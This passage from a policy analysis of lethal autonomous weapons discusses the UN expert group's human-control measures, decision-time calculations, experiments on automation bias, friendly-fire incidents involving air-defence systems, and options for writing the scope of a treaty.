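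The ICRC suggested the most useful approach to this dispute. It said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander who sends drones into an empty desert for ten minutes may control their effects very well without intervening again, while one who supervises a video feed from a crowded town may not have that control.

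### The measures in the September 2026 report

The GGE's 2023 report translates human control into a few practical measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* shows that the group had already called for limits on types of target, duration and scope three years earlier. The 2023 report also calls for limits on the scale of an operation and says that people should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible.

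The December 2025 draft also listed the number of engagements, meaning the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. This item was no longer in the draft by the final week, when Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. A commander could reasonably treat the number of attacks as part of the scale of an operation, but an explicit limit is easier to check. A gun with a full magazine can repeat one mistake until it runs out of ammunition, whereas ten drones with one warhead each can make at most ten mistakes.

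None of the limits is numerical. The ICRC acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or time, and noted that parts of it required only that users "can" do certain things. An order to attack "vehicles" across a whole province for a month would still limit targets, area and duration. IHL might well forbid the order anyway, but the reason could not be found in the list of measures.

Delegations also disagreed about whether an army has to take every measure. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary from case to case. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or think they must all apply together, and it wanted states to respond to their own circumstances. Under Canada's approach, an army could do without a way to deactivate a weapon if it had limited the weapon's area of operation tightly enough. That might be safe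 for a munition that runs out of fuel in five minutes, but hardly for one that stays in the air all day.

Another measure covers weapons that change their own task without human intervention. The December draft ruled out only significant changes. During the last week the chair adopted the word "material" throughout the text because he found terms like "substantially" ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. "Material" is not much clearer. Adding lorries to a list of tanks is surely a material change, but extending a search by two kilometres might or might not be.

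The final text is weaker on understanding than the July draft, which required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC had urged states to keep that paragraph. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four terms and a reference to ethical considerations. The text still requires that people can understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The chair had chosen "can" because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure. It is difficult, but armies ensure it for pilots and gunners by testing them before they may use a weapon.

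Before the adoption, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also said that the references do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the paragraph on mission parameters allows autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised.

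Turkey is right that the report creates no binding duty, and few delegations asked for constant control. Turkey and the ICRC both regard control over effects as part of existing law. Turkey uses this to resist any added obligation, whereas the ICRC concludes that armies already have to exercise such control, and it wants new prohibitions as well. Turkey's examples of permitted functions, navigation and self-protection, also differ greatly in risk. Navigation can mean steering a drone around a hill, which harms nobody, but self-protection can mean that the drone fires at whoever aims at it, which involves choosing a target.

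### Three weapons

The five conditions lead to different conclusions about a ship's gun that fires at missiles while a person supervises, a drone that has lost its radio link, and an unguarded barrier that sprays tear gas.

| Condition | Supervised gun | Drone without a link | Tear-gas barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Good on the open sea, poor near an airport | Whatever the commander knew at launch | Poor, because a camera does not show why somebody came |
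| Understanding | Usually good | Depends on testing and training | Good, because the mechanism is simple |
| Time | Seconds after detection, hours beforehand | None after the link fails | Possibly plenty, but nobody is there to use it |
| Power to intervene | Yes, if the crew is fast enough | None, unless the drone aborts by itself | None |
| Responsibility | The ship's captain | Whoever authorised the lost-link setting | Whoever installed it, perhaps years ago |

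Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected, using air defence as its example. Its delegate said that a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a threat arrives within seconds. That is a good reason to exercise control earlier. A ship's captain can decide when to switch an air defence gun to automatic, which directions it may fire in and how fast an object must approach before it counts as a missile. If the surrounding sea is clear of civilian traffic, these decisions probably amount to meaningful control. Near an airport, the same settings could endanger an airliner, so the captain should require human approval before the gun fires.

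Human control over the drone depends on what it does once the link fails. If it flies on to a tank that its pilot had already chosen, a human has selected the target, although the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If it starts searching for another tank, it becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The ICRC (2019) noted that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision and for deactivation or a fail-safe. A comparable fail-safe for the drone would be to return, land or destroy itself.

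The 2012 version of the American directive had a similar rule, which prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves after losing communications. The GGE's text is less clear. An army could argue that jamming made deactivation infeasible, and that the search for a new tank was within parameters a human had authorised before launch. That argument might be sound if the commander had deliberately approved such a search over a small area for a few minutes. It would be much weaker if the search was a default setting that nobody in the unit knew about.

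Of the three, the barrier is the hardest to justify operating without a human. A person on foot may take a minute to cross the ground in front of it, so a guard with a screen and a button could usually ask what they want before releasing any gas. There is no jamming or supersonic missile to make a guard impractical, and leaving one out only saves the owner a salary. The barrier could still pass the tracing test if the official who installed it knew exactly what it would do. It fails on tracking because it responds to someone fleeing a fire in the same way as to a burglar.

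### Whether the phrase is too vague for law

"Meaningful" has no obvious measure, and governments could sign a treaty that uses the word but interpret it differently. Soldiers would then learn only after an attack whether they had exercised enough control. According to the Lieber Institute's article, a rigid requirement could push operators into constant manual operation and slow their response to fast threats. But neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch asks for constant manual operation, so this risk is more a reason to draft the requirement carefully than to leave it out.

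Panama told the GGE that, after more than ten years of discussion, human control is neither new nor vague. That overstates how settled the term is, since delegates spent much of the final week on the order of the words. A better reply to the charge of vagueness is that the law of war already relies on undefined standards. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty attaches numbers to either word. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. Judges could ask a similar question about control. The United States objects to undefined terms, but it favors "appropriate", which is at least as open as "meaningful".

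The comparison is limited, though, because "excessive" became usable through cases, military manuals and public argument about particular attacks, while armies keep most of what they do with autonomous weapons secret. Practice can also lower a standard. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, that decades of automation had already made a minimal human role seem normal and acceptable. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" without defining it, governments could cite those systems as proof that they comply.

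A general standard therefore needs some firm rules to supplement it. The treaty could require control over effects in each attack, and also prohibit a weapon without a communications link from searching for new targets unless a commander has approved that search for that mission. Soldiers would then know what to do in common cases, and lawyers could apply the general standard to cases nobody foresaw.

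### Whether less harm justifies less control

A net that catches drones over an empty field needs less supervision than a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded approach would allow for this difference, as does the American exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Safeguards take staff and time, so an army that uses them on nets has less of both for supervising missiles.

The argument is much weaker when the weapon is aimed at people. Tear gas usually does less harm than a bullet, but a barrier that sprays ten people a night will spray people 3,650 times a year, and some of them may have asthma or be carrying a child. Police law also requires a reason for using force against a particular person, and a low risk of death is not such a reason.

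Low harm and short time are also separate reasons to relax control, and often only one of them applies. The ship's gun can do terrible damage, but its crew may have no time to do anything except let it fire. The barrier does less damage and usually leaves time for a human decision. If expected harm alone set the level of control, the barrier could run unattended, but the gun would need human approval that might come too late.

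A more sensible approach would base the amount of testing, training and senior approval a weapon needs on its expected harm, and treat the human decision to fire separately. For force against people, a person should make that decision each time, whether the weapon fires gas or bullets. For force against objects, a commander could authorise firing in advance when waiting would make the defence fail and the area is clear of civilians. The barrier's owner would have to pay a guard, while little would change for the ship.

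## How time pressure weakens human control

The supervisor of a ship's gun has the authority to stop it but may have only seconds to do so. That time depends on the threat's speed, how soon the sensors detect it and how long the weapon takes to respond. People often blame short deadlines for mistakes that had other causes, and the army sets some deadlines itself.

### The decision window

A rough formula gives the time left for a human decision, or decision window:

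decision window = distance / speed − time to detect and classify − time the response needs

Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 metres per second. The curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is about 27 km away, 90 seconds before it arrives. If the radar and its software need 15 seconds to confirm and classify the object, and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to launch and meet it at a safe distance, an officer has 50 seconds to decide whether to launch. If five such missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has 10 seconds for each.

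The window shrinks proportionally more than the flight time because the 40 seconds of deductions stay the same. A missile twice as fast would arrive in 45 seconds, cutting the window from 50 seconds to 5. If the radar first sees the slower missile at 12 km, there is no window. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second needs nine minutes to cover 27 km, which leaves 500 seconds, although a small drone may not be detected until it is much closer.

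Software that classifies objects faster gives an officer more time to decide. An army can let the officer spend the extra seconds thinking or use them to assign the officer more targets.

A person's role determines what they can do in the time available. If the weapon needs a person's approval to attack, that person has a say over every target. Some supervisors are alerted to each target in time to veto it. Others only watch the system as a whole, ready to switch it off.

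| Time per target | Approval | Veto | Supervision of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | Enough to check course, height and transponder | Enough to make the same checks and refuse | The supervisor can follow each engagement |
| 10 seconds | Enough for one or two checks | Enough to stop an obvious mistake | The supervisor may notice that something is wrong, but can't judge each target |
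| 2 seconds | The officer says yes unread, or the missile gets through | The weapon usually fires first | The supervisor can stop the next shot |
| None | The defence fails | The veto exists only on paper | Only the earlier settings matter for the first shot |

An officer who has two seconds per target to approve a shot, and who wants to survive, has a strong reason to approve every one. If the officer does, the weapon works much like an automatic gun with a short delay.

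### Experiments on automation bias

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, warned in a 2004 paper on decision aids that people tend not to look for evidence against a computer's answer, and that short deadlines can make this worse. In a test of automation bias published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then let them change their answers after advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew the least were slightly inclined to distrust it.

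Neither work tested soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft exercise with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to prove bad advice wrong, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, had reportedly undergone extensive testing, while reported testing made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

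The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The number of trials counted roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

The experiment tested whether people accept bad advice, but not whether they notice errors the machine does not flag, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. The cadets also took a median of only 12 minutes to complete the survey, whereas a missile-defence crew may see correct output for weeks before the first serious mistake. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people catch fewer errors when a system is consistently accurate.

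*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no automation bias among serving soldiers. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explained that more detailed information removed the difference, and added that this was a single study with clear limitations.

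Australian researchers ran simulations in which people decided whether to shoot, with or without AI that labels what a camera sees. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes the design. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre on such simulations suggested that people may sometimes ignore the AI's data. This is the best evidence here against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests, because the simulations used military personnel and a realistic screen.

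But people who trust a colleague more than a program can still approve suggestions from both too quickly. The Israeli results are also compatible with the 20-second reviews that officers described for Lavender, because an order to approve quickly would produce such reviews even among people who dislike the software. Kahn and colleagues similarly warn that procedures can direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

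### Experiments that shortened the deadline

The West Point study gave participants 7 or 10 seconds per picture, but it also varied the pictures' difficulty and did not report a separate effect of time. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments that did isolate time. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, people searched X-rays of luggage and accepted many of a decision aid's wrong recommendations. They performed worse under a shorter deadline, with or without the aid. Tatasciore and Loft found in 2024 that people who assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's mistakes when they had less time.

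Salatino and colleagues then tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each played a drone operator and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. The participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 percent of the morally difficult ones. The researchers had expected a 4-second deadline to change these choices, but reported no such effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average rating of how responsible they felt fell from 75 to 69 with AI advice, and from 73 to 71 with the shorter deadline.

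A related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, included AI advice that was sometimes obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a bad choice when the AI recommended it, but a shorter deadline did not strengthen this effect. Outside the military, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure in AI-assisted pathology did not make automation bias more frequent but did make the resulting errors worse, apparently because people gave the AI's answer more weight.

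| Study | Soldiers or cadets? | Deadlines compared | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey | No | 9 and 4.5 seconds | Worse performance, with or without the aid |
| Tatasciore and Loft | No | 25 and 12 seconds | People missed more of the automation's errors |
| Salatino and colleagues | Yes | 15 and 4 seconds | No reported change in attacks, slightly less felt responsibility |
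| *Split-Second Decisions* | Yes | Low and high pressure | No increase in following wrong advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | No | With and without pressure | Errors no more frequent, but more severe |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and public | 10 and 7 seconds, mixed with difficulty | Not separated |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Yes | None reported | Not tested |

The evidence that time pressure makes people defer to machines is therefore weaker than people debating autonomous weapons usually assume, particularly for soldiers. But 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. People can also reject obviously wrong advice in seconds, whereas the luggage screeners had to search an image before they could tell that the aid was wrong. A missile-defence crew is probably closer to the screeners' position, because a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled as a missile appears on the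 screen as a missile.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat.

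That is a short time for a captain in a gun battle, but it is more than four times the window in the missile example and enough to check whether an aircraft is climbing. The display made this check needlessly hard because it showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so a sailor had to compare readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

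Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a computer's correct output. But the crew seem to have misread the output more than distrusted it, so a clearer display would probably have helped more than greater trust in the computer.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed it, fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. It also found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the battery lacked its usual communications with other units and that the Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to spot a false alarm. If they had waited,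 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer told the crews to ready their launchers as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once its launchers were ready. If so, the officer had not decided to fire.

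A US Defense Science Board panel concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. During the main fighting in Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low rate of false alarms put coalition aircraft in danger. The panel wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

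More time might have saved the Tornado, but narrower criteria or a working link to other units might also have saved it without any extra time. It is less clear that another minute would have saved Flight 655, because the crew had already misinterpreted several readings. A rule that only guaranteed a minimum decision time would have left most of these faults in place.

### Deadlines that commanders set

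When an officer reviews a list of buildings as possible targets, the deadline comes mainly from the pace at which the army wants to attack, rather than from an incoming missile. Shereshevsky contrasts a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Even at that pace, reviews need not be hurried, because five people dividing the 50 targets over an eight-hour day could spend 48 minutes on each target.

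Commanders can reply that some targets, such as a rocket crew, may drive off within minutes, so an officer who asks for another hour loses the chance to strike. This justifies a quick decision about that crew, but not about a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow.

Shereshevsky's larger concern is that faster software could increase destruction even if every target is lawful. IHL permits armies to attack military targets but does not require them to attack every one, and armies have often stopped because they could not find or strike any more. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether an army determined to destroy a great deal would have done much less without the software.

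### Control exercised in advance

Adding reviewers would not give a ship under missile attack more time to respond. The Phalanx gun engages missiles in roughly the last two kilometres of their flight, which the illustrative missile would cross in under seven seconds. If the gun waited for approval each time, it would often fail, and the crew could die because of a safeguard meant to protect other people.

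Defenders of automatic response argue that humans can exercise control before the attack by setting the types of target, the area and the duration. They can then make decisions in advance that an operator would otherwise have to make in the short time available to respond. The target type determines what the gun treats as a missile, the area determines who else might be in the line of fire, and the duration limits how long those judgments must remain correct.

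Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, relies on another decision made in advance. Planners choose which places to protect, and they can take months to do it. During an attack, the system's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system does not fire at rockets heading for open ground. A soldier who has seconds to consider a launch doesn't need to judge whether a particular street is worth protecting.

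Czechia defended such systems in Geneva with a similar argument. Its delegate said states should consider both how a system is built and what people and machines each do in a particular operation, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 31 August. How well controlled the same gun is could then vary from one operation to another, which seems right.

Settings chosen in advance can still omit something important. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the battleship, though nobody died. The settings had not allowed for a friendly ship's decoys.

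### Civilians, human targets and crises

Near civilian air traffic, a minimum target speed is one of the more useful settings. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second and flies much more slowly near an airport. A gun set not to fire at anything slower than 280 metres per second would spare airliners, but it would also let many cruise missiles through. Attack drones are harder to separate from civilian aircraft by speed, since many fly no faster than a small private plane. But slow objects usually leave the most time to decide. If the radar detects a drone early enough to leave 500 seconds, an officer can call air traffic control before firing. A person therefore has time to check many of the objects that software is likely to confuse with civilian aircraft.

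When a fast missile approaches through crowded airspace, a commander may have no time to approve a shot and no settings that reliably protect civilians. The remaining options are to keep airliners away, move the ship or accept the risk. Iran could have kept airliners away on the night its forces shot down Flight 752, but did not. Interceptors fired over a town pose a different risk because their debris falls on the people below. Planners can weigh that risk beforehand against the harm from letting a rocket land.

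The case for automatic response is much weaker when the targets are people. An object flying at a warship at 300 metres per second is normally an attack, but innocent people walk towards soldiers every day. People on foot also approach slowly enough for a guard to question them, as at the tear-gas barrier. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes more than three minutes to cover 300 metres.

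An attacker with a rifle doesn't need to come closer, so a gun that returned fire within a second might save a soldier from the next bullet. This is probably the best argument for automatic force against people. However, a sensor that locates the shot may not detect the family in the next room, and returning fire doesn't stop the bullet already in the air. Similarly, shooting down a rocket protects the town beneath it, but shelling the launch site doesn't stop that rocket. An army may have good reason to attack the crew before it can fire again, but that is an attack on people, and somebody still has to check the site.

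In a crisis between states, a shot fired automatically could start a war that neither government wanted. Shooting down a crewed aircraft that flew too close could do this, but destroying an incoming missile is unlikely to, since the other side has already fired. If both sides had automatic systems, each might respond to the other several times before a minister could intervene.

A false alarm in 1983 shows how human judgment can catch a machine's error. On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. The system only provided warnings and would not have fired a weapon by itself, but Petrov drew on an understanding of nuclear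 strategy that the system had not used to classify the launches.

During a crisis, a government could limit automatic fire to incoming munitions and require a human decision before attacking anything with a crew. This would give up some protection, because an aircraft is easier to stop before it launches its missiles. Few commanders would accept that in open war, but the extra risk to one ship may be worth taking before a war has started.

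### Time-critical defence in the US directive

US Directive 3000.09 makes some of these distinctions. It exempts a weapon from the senior review for autonomous weapons if an operator supervises it, it attacks only materiel targets and it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defenders can deal with one by one. The exempted weapon must defend an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

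Because the exemption covers only weapons that target materiel, automatic guns that target people still need senior review. This limit arguably does not protect people inside a target, since a Tornado jet with two airmen on board still counts as materiel. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is harder to justify than the one for crewed vehicles, because a commander can accept the loss of an empty boat more easily than the death of a ship's crew, and so has less reason to save a few seconds by firing automatically.

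Supervision under the directive is a fairly modest safeguard. The operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but not necessarily before the first shot. This could prevent a second mistake by a gun that fires many rounds at one missile after another, but a Patriot's first interceptor may already have killed an aircraft's crew. Like the exemption for jammers, the exemption for supervised weapons waives only the senior review.

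### Approvals that go out of date

A commander who has hours to think can also lose control, by approving an attack that the weapon carries out much later. Brazil made its proposal on timing because of this concern. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 31 August, Brazil's delegate said that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons need not raise the same concern, because they operate for a relatively short time and operators have a better idea of the circumstances when the weapon strikes. Brazil was particularly concerned about munitions that search for a long time and are designed for use against people.

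Ireland's delegate said that the longer a system operates "in space and time", the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades, which makes it harder to hold anybody accountable.

The illustrative figures in the table below show how quickly a commander's assessment that a target area has no civilians in it can become outdated. Each figure is the probability that no civilian has entered the area since the commander last looked, assuming that the chance of one entering in any given minute is 1 percent in a town and 0.01 percent in a desert.

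| Time since the last look | Town | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | 55% | 99.4% |
| 6 hours | 3% | 96.5% |

If the commander wants to be 95 percent sure that nobody has entered, the approval lasts about five minutes in the town and eight and a half hours in the desert. Real traffic is less regular, and people leave as well as arrive, but the example shows why one time limit for every weapon would be too long for towns or needlessly short for deserts. It also shows why a commander who approves a six-hour search over a town has not really assessed most of the attacks that might follow.

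Delegates found it hard to put the required human control into words. The chair first proposed that an attack would fall outside the category of autonomous weapons only if personnel determined "the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Britain shared this concern and preferred "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil accepted as closer to its original idea. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances either, and suggested "anticipated" or "general" circumstances.

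Bangladesh pointed out that a commander could set a broad period and let the weapon's software determine when to strike within it. The adopted reference to timing does not clearly solve this problem. A commander who authorizes a strike at "any time before Thursday", for example, may know very little about who will be near the target when the weapon strikes.

States have dealt with the same problem in older weapons by limiting how long the weapons stay dangerous. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited floating contact mines that stayed dangerous for more than an hour after the people who laid them had lost control of them. Under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.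 These limits are far too long for a drone over a town, but they show that states can agree on specific time limits.

Directive 3000.09 is more flexible. It requires systems to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator again. This deals well with a munition that has run past its limit, but it does not prevent a commander from setting too generous a limit.

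Asking again requires a radio link, which an enemy may jam. Turkey told the GGE that some systems must keep limited autonomy to complete their missions or defend themselves when communications fail, and worried that the draft's measures could interfere. An expiry time set by the commander before launch avoids much of this difficulty, because the drone's clock runs without a link and can trigger the same return or landing as a lost-link fail-safe.

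## Ways to write the scope into rules

Before setting any rules, treaty drafters would have to say which machines count as autonomous weapons. They could define the weapons narrowly and ban them all. They could define them broadly, ban some and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Or they could write separate rules for weapons, targeting software and policing.

### Three designs

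China is the best-known supporter of a narrow definition. In papers to the GGE, it has said it would ban weapons that are lethal, run without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once they start, strike regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An article on these papers, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, calls this threshold extremely high. Chinese delegates interviewed for the article disagreed because they thought rapid progress, especially in the United States, could soon produce weapons with no human oversight.

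Even if they are right about the technology, an army has little reason to build a weapon it can't switch off. A maker could also avoid the ban by adding an abort command. The ban would be fairly easy to check, since an inspector could ask to see the off switch work. But it would not cover nearly any of the weapons described so far, from the Phalanx gun to a drone that hunts tanks. Narrow bans are more useful when they prohibit something armies might want, as the protocol on blinding lasers does.

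Most states that want a treaty prefer two tiers. In their *Working paper* (2025), Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland wrote for 42 CCW parties, including France, Germany and Pakistan, that the GGE's draft followed this approach. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states conclude such a treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research counted 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general, many more than backed negotiations on the GGE's text.

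The American delegate also said in September that the draft dealt well with the need to identify prohibitions and develop a regulatory framework, according to the United Nations transcript. But the United States sees no need for new legal limits, so its upper tier of prohibitions would contain only what IHL already forbids.

With two tiers, states can accept a broad definition, because a ship's gun that shoots at missiles would face only light requirements. But every government will argue that its own weapons belong in the lower tier. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) offers a way to sort weapons, by writing rules about their target profiles. Negotiators might ban profiles of people, allow profiles of tanks within limits on time and area, and require little more than testing for profiles of incoming missiles. A weapon would then move to the upper tier as soon as somebody loaded a profile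 of a person. In principle this handles repurposing well, but an inspector would have to see the file to know which profile was loaded.

Negotiators could write separate rules for weapons, targeting software and policing: a capability test for weapons, a duty to verify machine-made target lists, and a requirement that an officer control each use of force in policing. No large group of states has proposed such a package, though each part has supporters. Amnesty International wants a ban that covers police, and Heyns asked human rights bodies to work on the subject alongside disarmament bodies.

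The table compares the designs, assuming that the two-tier rules use the GGE's September definition and stay inside the CCW.

| Case | Narrow ban with China's five features | Two-tier rules | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts tanks for six hours | Not covered | Covered, with limits on its use | Weapons rules |
| Drone that hunts people | Not covered if someone can stop it | Covered, but banned only if states add such a ban | Weapons rules |
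| Border tower that fires tear gas by itself in peacetime | Not covered | Not covered | Policing rules |
| Target list like Lavender's, approved by officers | Not covered | Not covered | Targeting-software rules |
| Automatic tear-gas turret that soldiers use on crowds in occupied territory | Not covered | Doubtful | Disputed between weapons and policing rules |

The main weakness of separate rules, shown in the last row, is that a government could claim its machine belongs under whichever rules are weaker. Several states also dislike the idea of more forums. India told a preparatory meeting in September that states must avoid parallel mandates and sets of rules, and South Korea and South Africa warned against fragmentation, according to the United Nations transcript. They have a point if two bodies would define the same weapon differently. But the CCW cannot regulate a police force in peacetime,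 so rules made elsewhere for police would not duplicate anything.

### Purpose, design and technical criteria in older treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, covers materials that have both peaceful and military uses. It counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. A water company may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine. A cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town, as international investigators concluded the Syrian air force had done in Douma in 2018.

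This purpose test works because the quantity of a chemical is evidence of its purpose. Plastics makers use phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can compare the declaration with the plant's tanks and pipes. Software has no comparable quantity to check. An army can take a program that recognises people and guides a rescue drone, and copy it into 10,000 attack drones. Inspectors would have to infer the software's purpose from other evidence, such as orders for warheads or a cable between a camera and a launcher.

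Part of the convention's structure would still be useful. It combines a general definition, which covers chemicals nobody has invented yet, with lists of known chemicals that guide inspections. A treaty on autonomous weapons could add a list of equipment that states must report, and they could update the list without renegotiating the definition.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 sets its scope with a design test. It covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill, so a mine does not have to be lethal to be covered. Mines are a close comparison for autonomous weapons because UNODA's *What are LAWS?* lists them among weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions.

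The Claymore mine resembles the border tower. It throws steel balls in one direction, and soldiers can fire it with a hand switch or attach a tripwire. The treaty permits the switch but not the tripwire, although the mine is the same, just as the tower's launcher is the same whether a guard or the software fires it. However, someone examining the weapon from outside can find a tripwire but not the code that connects the tower's launcher to its classifier. A test based on what a weapon was designed to do is also of little use for software that the owner can redesign every month.

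A strict ban can also lose members when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses technical criteria to exempt some weapons from its ban. A munition is exempt if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these criteria. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground for a vehicle and fire at it. The negotiators therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to permit it, because such a weapon was less likely to scatter explosives across a village.

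Most of these criteria can be checked by examining and weighing a shell. The exception is whether a submunition detects a single target, which is the criterion most relevant to autonomous weapons. The treaty doesn't say how often the submunition must be right. Negotiators could set a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons, but a weapon's error rate would depend on the weather, the alert threshold and how many civilians were nearby. Numerical limits work better for physical features, such as how many warheads a drone carries and how long its battery lasts.

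### How anyone could check

Neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty has a standing inspectorate. Governments report their own stockpiles, and researchers and campaigners publish yearly reviews that compare those reports with evidence from battlefields. This works fairly well for weapons that leave fragments. A drone fragment may show that the drone had a camera and a computer, but not whether a pilot chose the target.

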